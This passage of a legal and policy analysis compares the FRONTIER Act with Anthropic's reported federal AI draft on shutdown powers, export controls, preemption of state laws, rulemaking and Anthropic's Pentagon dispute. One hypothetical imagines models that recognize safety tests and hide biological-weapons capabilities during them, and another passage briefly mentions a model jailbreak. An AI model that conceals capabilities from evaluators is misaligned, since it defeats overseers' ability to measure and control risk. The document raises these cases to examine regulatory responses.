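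The government therefore kept Fable 5 from the public for 18 days without going to a judge, holding a hearing or showing that 50 people might die. Commerce also didn't consult other departments. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the department didn't have to consult them.

Kessler also said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process. The threat may already have some effect. On the day Lutnick eased the Mythos restrictions, OpenAI released its newest model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. A law that took away the bureau's tools would weaken such requests.

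### Did the law allow it?

The shutdown shows what the government can do in practice, but Calvin's claim is about existing law, and the legal basis for the June order was uncertain.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for particular exports. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had regularly used them to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China but never issued one this broad.

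Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground obviously justifies cutting off ordinary users in a country like Canada.

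Using a model over the internet may not count as an export, which is the harder problem. The user types a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January, the House passed a bill to bring remote access under those controls, which suggests many members thought the department lacked the power to do so.

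Commerce could reply that access can give away the technology indirectly, because a foreign company could copy the model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States expressly excludes the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though someone with enough patience can reconstruct the source code from it.

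Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks, so he thinks they arguably cover a model's answers that contain such information. But he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answers, so Commerce would have trouble using his argument to defend it.

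The president's emergency economic powers look weaker still. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, and the Treasury already uses it to keep some cloud services from Russia. But the Berman Amendment forbids using the act to control "informational materials," which could include a chatbot's answers. Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on information technology, mainly covers technology coming into the country.

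Testing these arguments would be risky for a company, because a willful violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the usual court review. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its powers, as the customer did in June. But Lutnick withdrew the restrictions a week after the customer sued, which removed the main reason for a judge to decide the question.

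Even a lawful order would leave a large gap, because export controls restrict only foreign access. A company could comply with a letter like the one in June by checking every customer's passport and staffing its laboratory with US citizens. It could still sell the model to 200 million Americans, one of whom might be planning a biological attack, and keep using the model for its own research.

The first premise is therefore only partly true of the federal government. Officials can shut down a model quickly when the company can't separate its foreign users from the rest and would rather obey than fight, but they do not have a secure legal power to stop a model for everyone.

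### What could a state do?

None of the three state laws on frontier AI appears to let officials suspend a model because it is dangerous. Amodei describes all three as transparency legislation. Under California's SB 53, a company that breaks the commitments in its safety framework faces "monetary penalties," according to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill. A fine might persuade a company to withdraw a model, but it does not require the company to do so.

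State attorneys general would have to rely on older, more general law. Their best option is probably public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with public health or safety. A court can order someone to stop creating a nuisance, sometimes before any harm has happened. If an attorney general had strong evidence that a chatbot was teaching beginners to grow a deadly virus, a judge might order the company to withdraw the chatbot, and could issue a temporary order while the case continued.

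States have had mixed results using nuisance law against manufacturers. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes. But in 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products. An AI company would cite the Oklahoma decision. It would also argue that one state's judge shouldn't decide whether people in the other 49 may use a model, and that a catastrophe nobody has yet tried to cause is too speculative to justify blocking one.

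Consumer protection law offers a narrower way to block a model. A state could sue a company that advertised safeguards it knew didn't work, and a court could order the company to stop selling the model with those claims. The company might then be able to resume sales by correcting its advertising, without making the model safer.

State courts therefore have a power that might apply to a dangerous model, but it is largely untested for this purpose. Neither Hashim's article nor the Calvin comment it quotes names a case in which a state court has stopped a frontier model.

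### Who else could act under each bill?

Both bills would designate one federal process for stopping a model and rule out at least some others. Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would bar every federal agency and official, "including the President," from taking any action with the purpose or effect of restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, except through an emergency order. No other law could authorize such an action unless it expressly referred to section 8. An action that broke these rules would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

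Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft bars any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model. Hashim adds that the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Neither quotes the clauses.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Federal route | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | Blocking order from a federal court, at Commerce's request |
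| Other federal action | Barred if the ground is imminent catastrophic risk | Other agencies and officials may not suspend a model; the grounds are not established |
| Export controls | Remain for other grounds | Remain, according to Cimino |
| State legislatures and courts | No express bar on suspending a model | May not suspend a model on catastrophic-risk grounds |

The critics' objection therefore also applies partly to the FRONTIER Act, because a future administration might not be able to repeat the June shutdown under it. Sacks said the Fable 5 jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." If officials gave that reason and expected an attack that could do a billion dollars' damage, Anthropic could argue that they had acted on an imminent catastrophic risk and so had to use an emergency order. The government would answer that it was worried instead about foreign intelligence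 services obtaining the model.

This distinction could tempt officials to understate a danger. Calling it an imminent catastrophe would bind them to the deadlines and hearing rules for emergency orders, while calling it a risk of diversion to a foreign military would let them send an export-control letter with no fixed end date. A developer could ask a judge to examine whether the stated reason was the real one, since section 8 applies to any action taken "in substantial part" on catastrophic-risk grounds, but officials' motives are difficult to prove.

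Still, the FRONTIER Act would replace the power it takes away with a stronger one. An emergency order could cover American users and the company's internal use as well as foreigners, and it would have a clear basis in statute. The Act as a whole seems unlikely to make it harder for the federal government to stop a model in an emergency.

The Act also leaves more room for states. Its exclusivity clause applies only to federal officials, and section 9 preempts new state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but does not list suspending a model. California could probably still pass a law allowing a judge to suspend one, though it could not require a safety certificate before release, because the audit provision covers that kind of approval. Laws that don't target AI developers, such as public nuisance law, would remain. A developer could argue that a state order conflicted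 with the federal system for emergencies, but Congress could easily have extended the exclusivity clause to states.

### Would export controls survive Anthropic's draft?

Anthropic says the draft would add to existing federal powers. In the statement reproduced by Mowshowitz, Anthony Cimino wrote that the blocking power "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls." If so, Commerce could send another letter like the one in June and could also ask a court to block the model for Americans. The second premise would then be false for federal action.

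Cimino's statement is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's report that no other agency or official could suspend a model, but both could be right. The bar might apply only to suspensions for catastrophic risk, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, and leave export controls available for other reasons. Or the export-control bureau might not count as an "other" agency, because it is part of Commerce. Commerce could then still use its letters, but the Treasury could not use emergency economic powers to suspend a model. A journalist's paraphrase and a summary by the company's own lobbyist are not enough to determine which reading is correct.

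Even if the draft left export-control law untouched, it could make the June order harder to defend. Judges often presume that when Congress writes a detailed procedure for a particular problem, officials shouldn't avoid it by using an older, vaguer power. A company that received another letter could argue that Congress had now decided how to stop a dangerous model, and had required a judge, an imminent risk and a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Mayer Brown already uses similar reasoning when it treats the remote-access bill as evidence that Commerce doesn't yet have the power the bill would give it.

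Anthropic could address this by adding a sentence to the draft stating that nothing in it limits export controls or other national security powers. Such clauses are common in federal statutes. If the draft already has one, publishing that clause would answer much of the criticism.

For federal action, the claim that the draft makes a model harder to block is wrong if export controls fully survive, because Commerce would keep its present powers and gain one that covers Americans. If the draft ended or seriously weakened export controls, the claim would be right about speed and ease, because a letter took hours in June and a contested court case could take weeks. It would still be doubtful as a claim about law, since a court might have struck down the letter. Calvin's more precise wording is the least accurate version for federal courts, where the draft would make an order easier to get, because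 no federal statute now gives Commerce a clear right to ask for one on these grounds.

Mowshowitz wouldn't consider it much of a success if export controls survived, because he thinks their use in June damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. That is a good reason to write a better emergency power, but it doesn't show that the draft would remove the current one.

### The loss of state action

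Calvin's claim is much stronger when applied to states. Today, a state attorney general can at least ask a state court to stop a model, and a legislature can pass a law that makes this easier. If Hashim describes the draft correctly, it would bar both when the reason is catastrophic risk. The new blocking order wouldn't replace them, because only Commerce could request it.

Cimino's reply here is less convincing than his reply on federal powers. He says the draft preserves "the role of state common law on liability" and favors the states where it is ambiguous. But liability usually means paying compensation after someone has been hurt. The family of a person killed in an attack might still be able to sue the developer, but the state could not get an order to prevent the attack. Public nuisance is part of the common law, so an attorney general could argue that the exception covers it. An express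 ban on suspensions by state courts would probably defeat that argument.

If states could also regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models, as Cimino suggests, a state could require a company to build and test an off switch. That would be useful, but it is different from letting a state court order the company to use the switch.

How much the draft's ban on state action would reduce safety depends on whether Commerce could be relied on to act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that under present law Commerce would stop half of all dangerous models and states would stop a tenth of the rest, for a total of 55%. Without the states, Commerce would have to raise its own rate from 50% to 55% to keep the public equally safe, and a clearer legal power might well achieve that. But if Commerce were unwilling to regulate and would stop only 10% today, the total with the states would be 19%, and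 Commerce would have to nearly double its rate to match it. The ban would therefore matter most under an administration that took little interest in AI safety.

The loss could also grow with time. Hashim writes that stronger state laws are "imminent," and a comparison with today's law leaves them out. Preempting a nuisance claim that no state has ever won against an AI company might change little, but preventing every state from creating a proper emergency power would change more and leave only federal officials able to step in.

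Mowshowitz (2026) was more cautious than Calvin. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on 27 October, he called the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing," given how much state law it would preempt. His claim is easier to defend than Calvin's because it doesn't require showing that a state court would have stopped a model under present law.

In late October, Anthropic told California's governor that it supported a state power to seek a blocking order in court, which suggests that the company sees value in state action. As Hashim describes Anthropic's draft, it would have prevented California from using such a power on catastrophic-risk grounds. To make its two positions consistent, the company would have to remove or narrow the draft's ban on state suspensions.

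## What would happen to state AI laws?

Apart from the reported ban on state suspensions, the two bills would preempt state laws on roughly the same subjects. Both would stop states from regulating what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, how outsiders evaluate developers and which incidents developers report. These subjects make up most of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Hashim writes that Anthropic's draft would treat the three laws much as the FRONTIER Act would.

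### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. For example, most employers must pay at least the federal minimum wage, and many states require more. A federal ceiling is a limit that states may not exceed, even if their voters want stricter rules.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a security incident, while the FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours. The federal deadline would bring California faster reports whether it was a floor or a ceiling for state rules. But California could later require reports within 24 hours only if the federal deadline was a floor, which would let states set stricter ones.

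The FRONTIER Act would bar states from setting stricter rules on the subjects it covers. Brad Carson of ARI objected to this feature in the June discussion draft, telling Roll Call that it would turn a floor set by the states into a federal ceiling.

### What the FRONTIER Act would forbid

Section 9 of the bill text on Trahan's website forbids states and local governments to adopt or enforce any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

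- **Transparency:** disclosing how a developer manages catastrophic risks, the results of its tests for them, or related facts about a model.
- **Outside auditing and verification:** any assessment of a developer's work on catastrophic risk by someone else. This includes certificates required before release and demands for access to model weights or training data.
- **Incident reporting:** telling any state body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

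The section also lists four powers that states keep. They can apply general laws that don't target AI developers, such as fraud law. They can regulate the businesses and people who use AI, for example by forbidding hospitals to rely on a chatbot's diagnosis without a doctor. They can protect minors, including through age checks and parental controls. They can also set rules for the AI they buy, so California could probably still refuse to buy models from a company that skipped an extra safety test.

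The word "new" makes the ban ambiguous. If it means obligations that a state adopts after the Act passes, all three existing laws would survive. If it means obligations beyond those in the Act, a state could keep enforcing duties identical to the federal ones. Rep. Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is "aimed at" SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, so the sponsors evidently expect it to displace at least part of them. But a court would start with the bill's words, and Congress could avoid years of litigation by naming the laws in the text.

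If section 9 does override the state laws, it would do so before all the federal duties began, because it has no start date and would apply as soon as the Act passed. Large developers would then have a year to publish their first federal framework and commission their first audit, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up its channel for incident reports. During that time, a company could withdraw the framework it had published under California's law without breaking state or federal law. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal one replaced it.

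### Gaps and remaining state powers

Section 9 would also stop states from requiring reports of some incidents that developers would not have to report to the federal government. The Act requires reports only about frontier models, but the ban covers incidents involving any "AI model". Suppose thieves steal a capable model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the federal threshold. The developer would not have to tell Commerce, and a state could not pass a law requiring the developer to report the theft to the state. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so this gap could cover many models. A court might read the ban more narrowly because its heading refers to "frontier AI", but the text below the heading does not.

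This is less of a problem in the other two areas, because they concern "catastrophic risks", which the Act defines as risks from frontier models. A state could therefore argue that it may still require safety reports on smaller models. Oddly, states could then demand more information about smaller models than about the largest ones.

States would keep more power over requirements other than disclosure, auditing and reporting. For example, section 9 does not seem to forbid a law requiring every AI company to be able to shut down its models within an hour. The exception for rules on AI users applies only if a state imposes no duties on developers over training or release. A developer might cite that condition against the shutdown law, but it limits only that exception and does not extend the ban.

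But the state would have trouble finding out whether the company had obeyed. It could not require an outside inspection of the shutdown system, because the auditing ban covers checks on compliance with any rule that reduces catastrophic risk. Nor could it require a report if the system failed, because the reporting ban covers failures of safety measures. The state might have to wait for a whistleblower or a news story before suing.

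### The three laws and the attorneys general

On the sponsors' reading, SB 53 would lose its duties to publish a framework, report on new models and report incidents. Its whistleblower protections would probably survive, because section 9 covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees. Those protections would matter more under the FRONTIER Act than under the June draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a section of that draft that would have forbidden developers to retaliate against whistleblowers, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such protection.

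RAISE would lose its similar duties, and New York's Department of Financial Services could no longer add to them through rulemaking. SB 315 would lose its yearly audits as well.

State attorneys general would keep a substantial role, though they would enforce federal duties instead of their own states' rules. Those who opted in would receive incident reports, risk summaries and redacted audit reports, and could sue over violations. The 47 states that have no frontier AI law would gain from this, because the attorney general of Ohio or Texas would not have to wait for the state legislature to act before suing a developer for hiding an incident. Only the US Attorney General could go to court to enforce an emergency order.

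### What changed from the June draft

The June draft would have overridden many more state laws, but only for three years. Its preemption covered any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models, so it would probably have blocked the one-hour shutdown law that section 9 seems to allow. Bullock judged the draft "net-negative as written" because its preemption was so broad.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labor groups. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause, which addresses the complaint about breadth, and three Democrats sponsored it.

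Unlike the June draft, though, Section 9 never expires, so states could regain their powers over the three subjects only if Congress changed the law. The June draft would have let state regulation return after three years, giving developers a reason to accept a stronger federal law before then. Carson's group and others who worry about a ceiling might reasonably ask for both the FRONTIER Act's narrow scope and the June draft's expiry date.

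### Preemption in Anthropic's draft

Press accounts summarize the preemption clause in Anthropic's draft without quoting it. Stanciuc reports that the clause covers public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, the same three subjects as section 9, and does not preempt laws on child safety or civil rights. In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz, Cimino adds that states could still pass whistleblower laws and that the draft preserves state common law on liability. It is unclear whether the clause expires or whether it covers developers of smaller models.

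Cimino also says that the draft "favors state powers" wherever its language is ambiguous. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule, which could matter in court. Courts used to presume that Congress did not intend to override state law unless it clearly said so. But in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court declined to apply that presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause, which both of these bills have. If the FRONTIER Act contained Anthropic's rule, a judge unsure what "new" meant would have to choose the reading that left the state laws in force.

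| State measure | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Barred, on the sponsors' reading | Barred |
| Protection of minors | Preserved | Preserved |
| Civil rights laws | Preserved for AI users and deployers; bias rules for developers seem outside the ban | Preserved |
| Whistleblower laws | Not mentioned, but probably survive | Preserved |
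| Lawsuits for compensation | Probably survive as general law, but IVOs have broad immunity | Common law on liability preserved |
| State purchasing rules | Preserved | Not established |
| Standards for evaluators | States might regulate auditors directly | Apparently barred; Anthropic has promised a state role |
| Ability to shut down a model | Apparently allowed, without outside checks | Unclear; Anthropic has promised a state role |
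| Ambiguous cases | No special rule | Decided in the states' favor |

Anthropic's draft is somewhat better for states on whistleblowers, liability and how to resolve ambiguity, because it addresses these issues explicitly, while the FRONTIER Act leaves them to the courts.

### Illinois's audits under each bill

Illinois's yearly audits are due to begin in 2028. After a year, the state might find that auditors are only checking paperwork, and its legislature might want them to test the models too.

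Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal audit would replace the Illinois one. Developers would notice little difference at first, because the two audit clauses are almost identical in wording. The Illinois attorney general could opt in, receive the redacted report and sue a company that skipped its audit. But the legislature could not add the testing requirement, because that would be a new obligation under any reading of the term. An IVO would still examine the models of the very largest developers, but not those of companies in the tier below.

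The legislature might try to regulate the auditors instead. Section 9 bans obligations on AI developers, and an accounting firm that audits one is not a developer. A law requiring a state license to audit AI companies in Illinois might therefore survive. Developers would object that it restricted whom they could hire, and might avoid it by using an auditor in another state.

Anthropic's draft would also end the Illinois audit, but it would have registered evaluators examine models as well as company practices every 180 days. Illinois would get the testing it wanted, twice as often, without passing a law. However, it would have no say in who did the testing. Evaluators could reportedly certify themselves, and Illinois could not demand better ones if they were careless. It is unclear whether a state attorney general could sue a company that skipped its evaluation.

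### Did the draft meet Anthropic's own test?

Anthropic has long preferred national rules on AI safety. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said federal rules would be better than a "patchwork of state regulations", but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. Anthropic also backed a Massachusetts bill whose AI provisions OpenAI opposed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Encode, whose general counsel later attacked the leaked draft, supported the Massachusetts bill too.

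Cimino says that since 2024 Anthropic has wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard", and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". Mowshowitz replies that the draft was not a very strong standard.

He is right if we judge by what Anthropic asked for in June. The company wanted any federal law that replaced state rules to match the strongest measures in its own framework, including standards for evaluators. The draft reportedly gives no one in the federal government the power to set those standards.

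The charge is harder to prove if the test is what the three state laws now require. None of them appears to let officials block a dangerous model, and only Illinois requires audits. On paper, Anthropic's draft goes further on both. But Cimino's own statement set a higher standard, that a national policy should generally be stronger and broader than what individual states *can* implement. Illinois, for example, could pass a law next year requiring licenses for evaluators. A federal law that prevented this without setting any standards of its own would be weaker than what a state could do, at least on that subject.

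Cimino's examples of ordinary preemption, the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules on high-risk medical devices, also do little to support his argument, because neither is very narrow. In 1983, the Supreme Court said that the federal government had taken over nearly the whole field of nuclear safety, leaving states mainly to decide whether they needed a power plant and could afford it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a medical device blocked many lawsuits by injured patients. Anthropic's draft would reportedly preserve such lawsuits, so it is narrower than the law on medical devices. Both federal systems also require government approval before anyone can operate a reactor or sell a high-risk device, while neither AI bill requires such approval.

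### What Anthropic said it would change

Cimino conceded in October that the draft's preemption language was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to match the June framework. He wanted the new text to make clearer that states would keep an important role in standards for independent evaluators and in rules on a lab's ability to shut down a model.

The revised text would need to specify whether a state's standards for evaluators apply only to companies based there or to every company whose models its residents use. In the second case, one large state could set the standard for the whole country.

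The promise would bring Anthropic's draft closer to the FRONTIER Act on shutdown capacity, a subject the Act already seems to leave to the states. Anthropic could go further by letting states inspect the shutdown systems they require.

Cimino gave a political reason for keeping some preemption. He said some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing an AI law that doesn't constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. This explains why a federal bill might need to limit the states, but not why Anthropic's first offer should have limited them in return for so little federal authority over evaluators.

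### The argument over one national rule

Supporters of a single national rule point out that a company usually trains a model once and releases it nationwide. They argue that if each state could set its own conditions, the strictest state would in effect decide for everyone, including people who could not vote there. Companies would also have to report the same incident to several governments under different deadlines and definitions. President Trump has urged Congress to override state AI rules, and many in the industry agree.

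In June, OpenAI proposed a plan that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as "reverse federalism." Congress would first write the substance of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 into federal law and then preempt the states. Residents of every state would get protections that only three had adopted, and companies would have one set of rules to follow. The FRONTIER Act is similar but adds licensed verification and emergency orders.

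The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is fairly weak so far. The three laws impose much the same transparency duties, and a company that spends billions of dollars on AI can afford to send a few extra reports. The complaint would be stronger if 20 states required different tests and audits. It would be strongest if two states had requirements that no company could meet at the same time, but anyone making this argument would need to show that this had happened or was likely.

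Opponents reply that states have produced most of the rules Congress now wants to adopt. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes states as "laboratories of democracy" that try different approaches to AI. It also finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. This suggests that states have been less reckless than supporters of preemption fear. If Congress had barred states from exceeding a federal standard after California acted, Illinois could not have added audits.

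State legislators made a broader version of this argument in June 2025, when 260 of them, from all 50 states, wrote to Congress opposing a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. They objected that it would stop states from experimenting when Congress had passed little AI legislation of its own. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium the next month. The objection applies less strongly to the two current bills, which would create federal duties in exchange for limiting state laws and would leave child protection to the states. It still applies where a bill would stop states from regulating a subject without regulating it federally, such as the theft of a model below the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

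Congress could get most of the benefit of a national rule while preempting less state law. It could set one federal form and one deadline for incident reports, since duplicate paperwork is the burden companies can most easily show. States could still require better auditors or stronger precautions, and Congress could override any state rule that proved unworkable.

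## Could the rules change as AI changes, and who should be trusted to change them?

If Congress limits what states can do, someone else has to keep the rules up to date. The FRONTIER Act gives most of that job to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Anthropic's draft would reportedly leave most of it to Congress.

### Rulemaking under the FRONTIER Act

Section 3 of the bill text on Trahan's website gives the Under Secretary 180 days from the Act's passage to issue:

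- minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, which the Under Secretary must then review at least once a year
- rules for licensing IVOs, including minimum requirements for their assessments
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger further duties.

The framework rules must cover, "at a minimum", every item that the Act requires a framework to explain. That wording suggests the Under Secretary could add to the list. For example, the Act doesn't require developers to test their sandboxes, but a rule on preparing for critical safety incidents might.

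The criteria for changes could matter a great deal, because companies update their models constantly. A developer must publish a new transparency report after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Releasing the weights would count, and adding a feature might. But if a developer retrained a model so that it became far better at hacking, then sold it exactly as before, the developer could argue that it had neither released a new model nor changed how it deployed the old one. The Under Secretary could use the criteria to reject that argument, as long as a court agreed that the criteria fit the Act's definition.

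All these rules must go through public notice and comment, and the department must respond to significant comments when it issues a final rule. The process often takes more than a year, so 180 days is ambitious. In an emergency, an agency can skip the comment period for "good cause", though courts read that exception narrowly. A later administration could loosen the rules, but it would have to go through the same process and give reasons that a court could review.

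The Act is flexible about how developers manage the dangers it lists, but the Under Secretary could not change which harms count as catastrophic, alter the casualty and damage figures, or lower the compute threshold.

### Leaving updates to Congress

According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would also override state laws on these subjects, only Congress could make the rules stronger.

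Nat Purser objects to Anthropic's draft because it would reportedly both override state laws and prevent a federal agency from revising the rules. California's SB 53 gives regulators little power to update it, but the state legislature can amend it or pass something stronger. A federal law that overrides the states can also work if a federal agency can revise the rules.

Congress is a poor substitute because it legislates slowly. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the seven weeks between the June discussion draft and the FRONTIER Act's introduction fast "for Congress on anything", but more than four months later the bill still wasn't law.

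Anthropic has made Purser's argument itself. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said regulators should be able to update rules to keep up with new developments. In June 2026 it wrote that AI would improve rapidly and that governance "needs to keep pace", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The draft does not seem to follow from either statement.

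Anthony Cimino acknowledged that the difficulty of updating the rules is one of four main criticisms of the draft. Hashim reports that Cimino suggested future policy proposals would address some of the problems beyond preemption. According to Mowshowitz, Cimino also said that some of Anthropic's ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, are so new that the company is still working out whether they can become legislation. Later proposals might well improve the draft before it passes, but Purser worries that after it passes, a good proposal from Anthropic or anyone else would still need an act of Congress.

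### A new danger a year after passage

Suppose that a year after either bill becomes law, researchers discover that the newest models can recognize a safety test and hide their biological weapons capabilities during it. Models that passed every standard test can help a beginner grow a deadly virus. The researchers also develop a better test that reveals most of the hidden capabilities.

Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have just published their first frameworks. The Under Secretary could propose a rule requiring every framework to include the better test. The rule would be ready about six months later if the department took comments for two months and needed another four to finish. A developer that then refused to use the test could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

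The very largest developers might not have an IVO yet, because the duty to use one could take two years to begin. Once IVOs were working, they would have a reason to adopt the better test before the rule required it, because the Under Secretary must revoke the license of an IVO whose methods have become obsolete.

Under Anthropic's draft, a good evaluator could also adopt the test immediately, and the next evaluation would be at most 180 days away, so some developers might face the better test sooner than under a federal rule. But a careless evaluator could keep using the old test. Commerce could recommend the new one, but reportedly could not require it, and neither could a state. Congress might have to amend the law to reach the one or two companies where the danger would be greatest because their evaluators had ignored the discovery.

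Now suppose the new ability is persuasion. Someone uses a model to frighten millions of depositors into emptying their accounts on the same day, and several banks fail. The model hasn't helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or escaped anyone's control, so neither bill's reported list of harms seems to cover this one. The Under Secretary couldn't add it by regulation, so Congress would have to add it to the FRONTIER Act too.

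The FRONTIER Act's bans on state disclosure and audit rules apply to catastrophic risks as the Act defines them, so a state could probably still require developers to test for dangerous persuasion and publish the results. It is unclear whether Anthropic's draft would allow this.

### The case for restraint

Purser's argument assumes that a regulator would use its power to strengthen the rules. An Under Secretary who disliked regulation could set the minimum requirements so low that almost any framework met them, and states could not compensate. A fixed law has an advantage here because duties that Congress writes into a statute are harder for a regulator to weaken. That advantage matters more if, as Bullock suspects, the current Secretary of Commerce is skeptical about AI safety.

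There was also a political reason to leave rulemaking out. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the White House had told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" less than three months before the June discussion draft. A bill without rulemaking might have looked easier to pass. That reason had weakened by the autumn, because the administration had moved toward more oversight of the most capable models.

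The best argument for limiting the government's powers is that it might abuse them. Bullock names rulemaking and emergency shutdown as the two main powers on which Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But he also says limiting both could make sense if the executive branch might abuse them against a company it disfavors. Anthropic has spent most of 2026 in court arguing that the government did something very similar to it.

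### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly ordered his department to designate the company a "supply chain risk". This label lets the government exclude a supplier from defense contracts because of potential vulnerabilities, such as a risk of spying or sabotage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

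The government canceled its military contracts with Anthropic. President Trump and Hegseth also ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) says that the Pentagon's formal determination was dated 3 March but did not reach the company until 19 March. Anthropic had already sued by then.

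It sued in two courts because the Pentagon had made two designations under different statutes, and the courts have so far disagreed.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. In her ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she found that Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond, and that the Pentagon had ignored safeguards Congress required, including a duty to consider less intrusive measures. On 27 August she set aside the designation before her. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wrote of the government's justification that "the record is slim." She concluded that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety.

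The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

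Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but says Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty could justify buying from another supplier, but it much less clearly justifies stopping a defense contractor from using Claude to write its marketing copy.

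On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive.

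### Does the fear of abuse explain the draft?

Politico published Anthropic's draft three days after that petition. Given that timing, Anthropic has good reason to fear enforcement against itself, even if, as Zvi Mowshowitz charges, it fears this more than weak enforcement against everyone. The public has reason to care too, because if officials can shut down a model to punish its developer, they can pressure a company that refuses to help with mass surveillance. They could also make other companies reluctant to speak openly about the dangers of their own models.

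This supports a strong role for judges in shutting down a model and helps explain why the draft tells the court to decide "without deference" to Commerce. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a war. A company that lost on that reasoning would naturally want the next judge to look at the evidence afresh.

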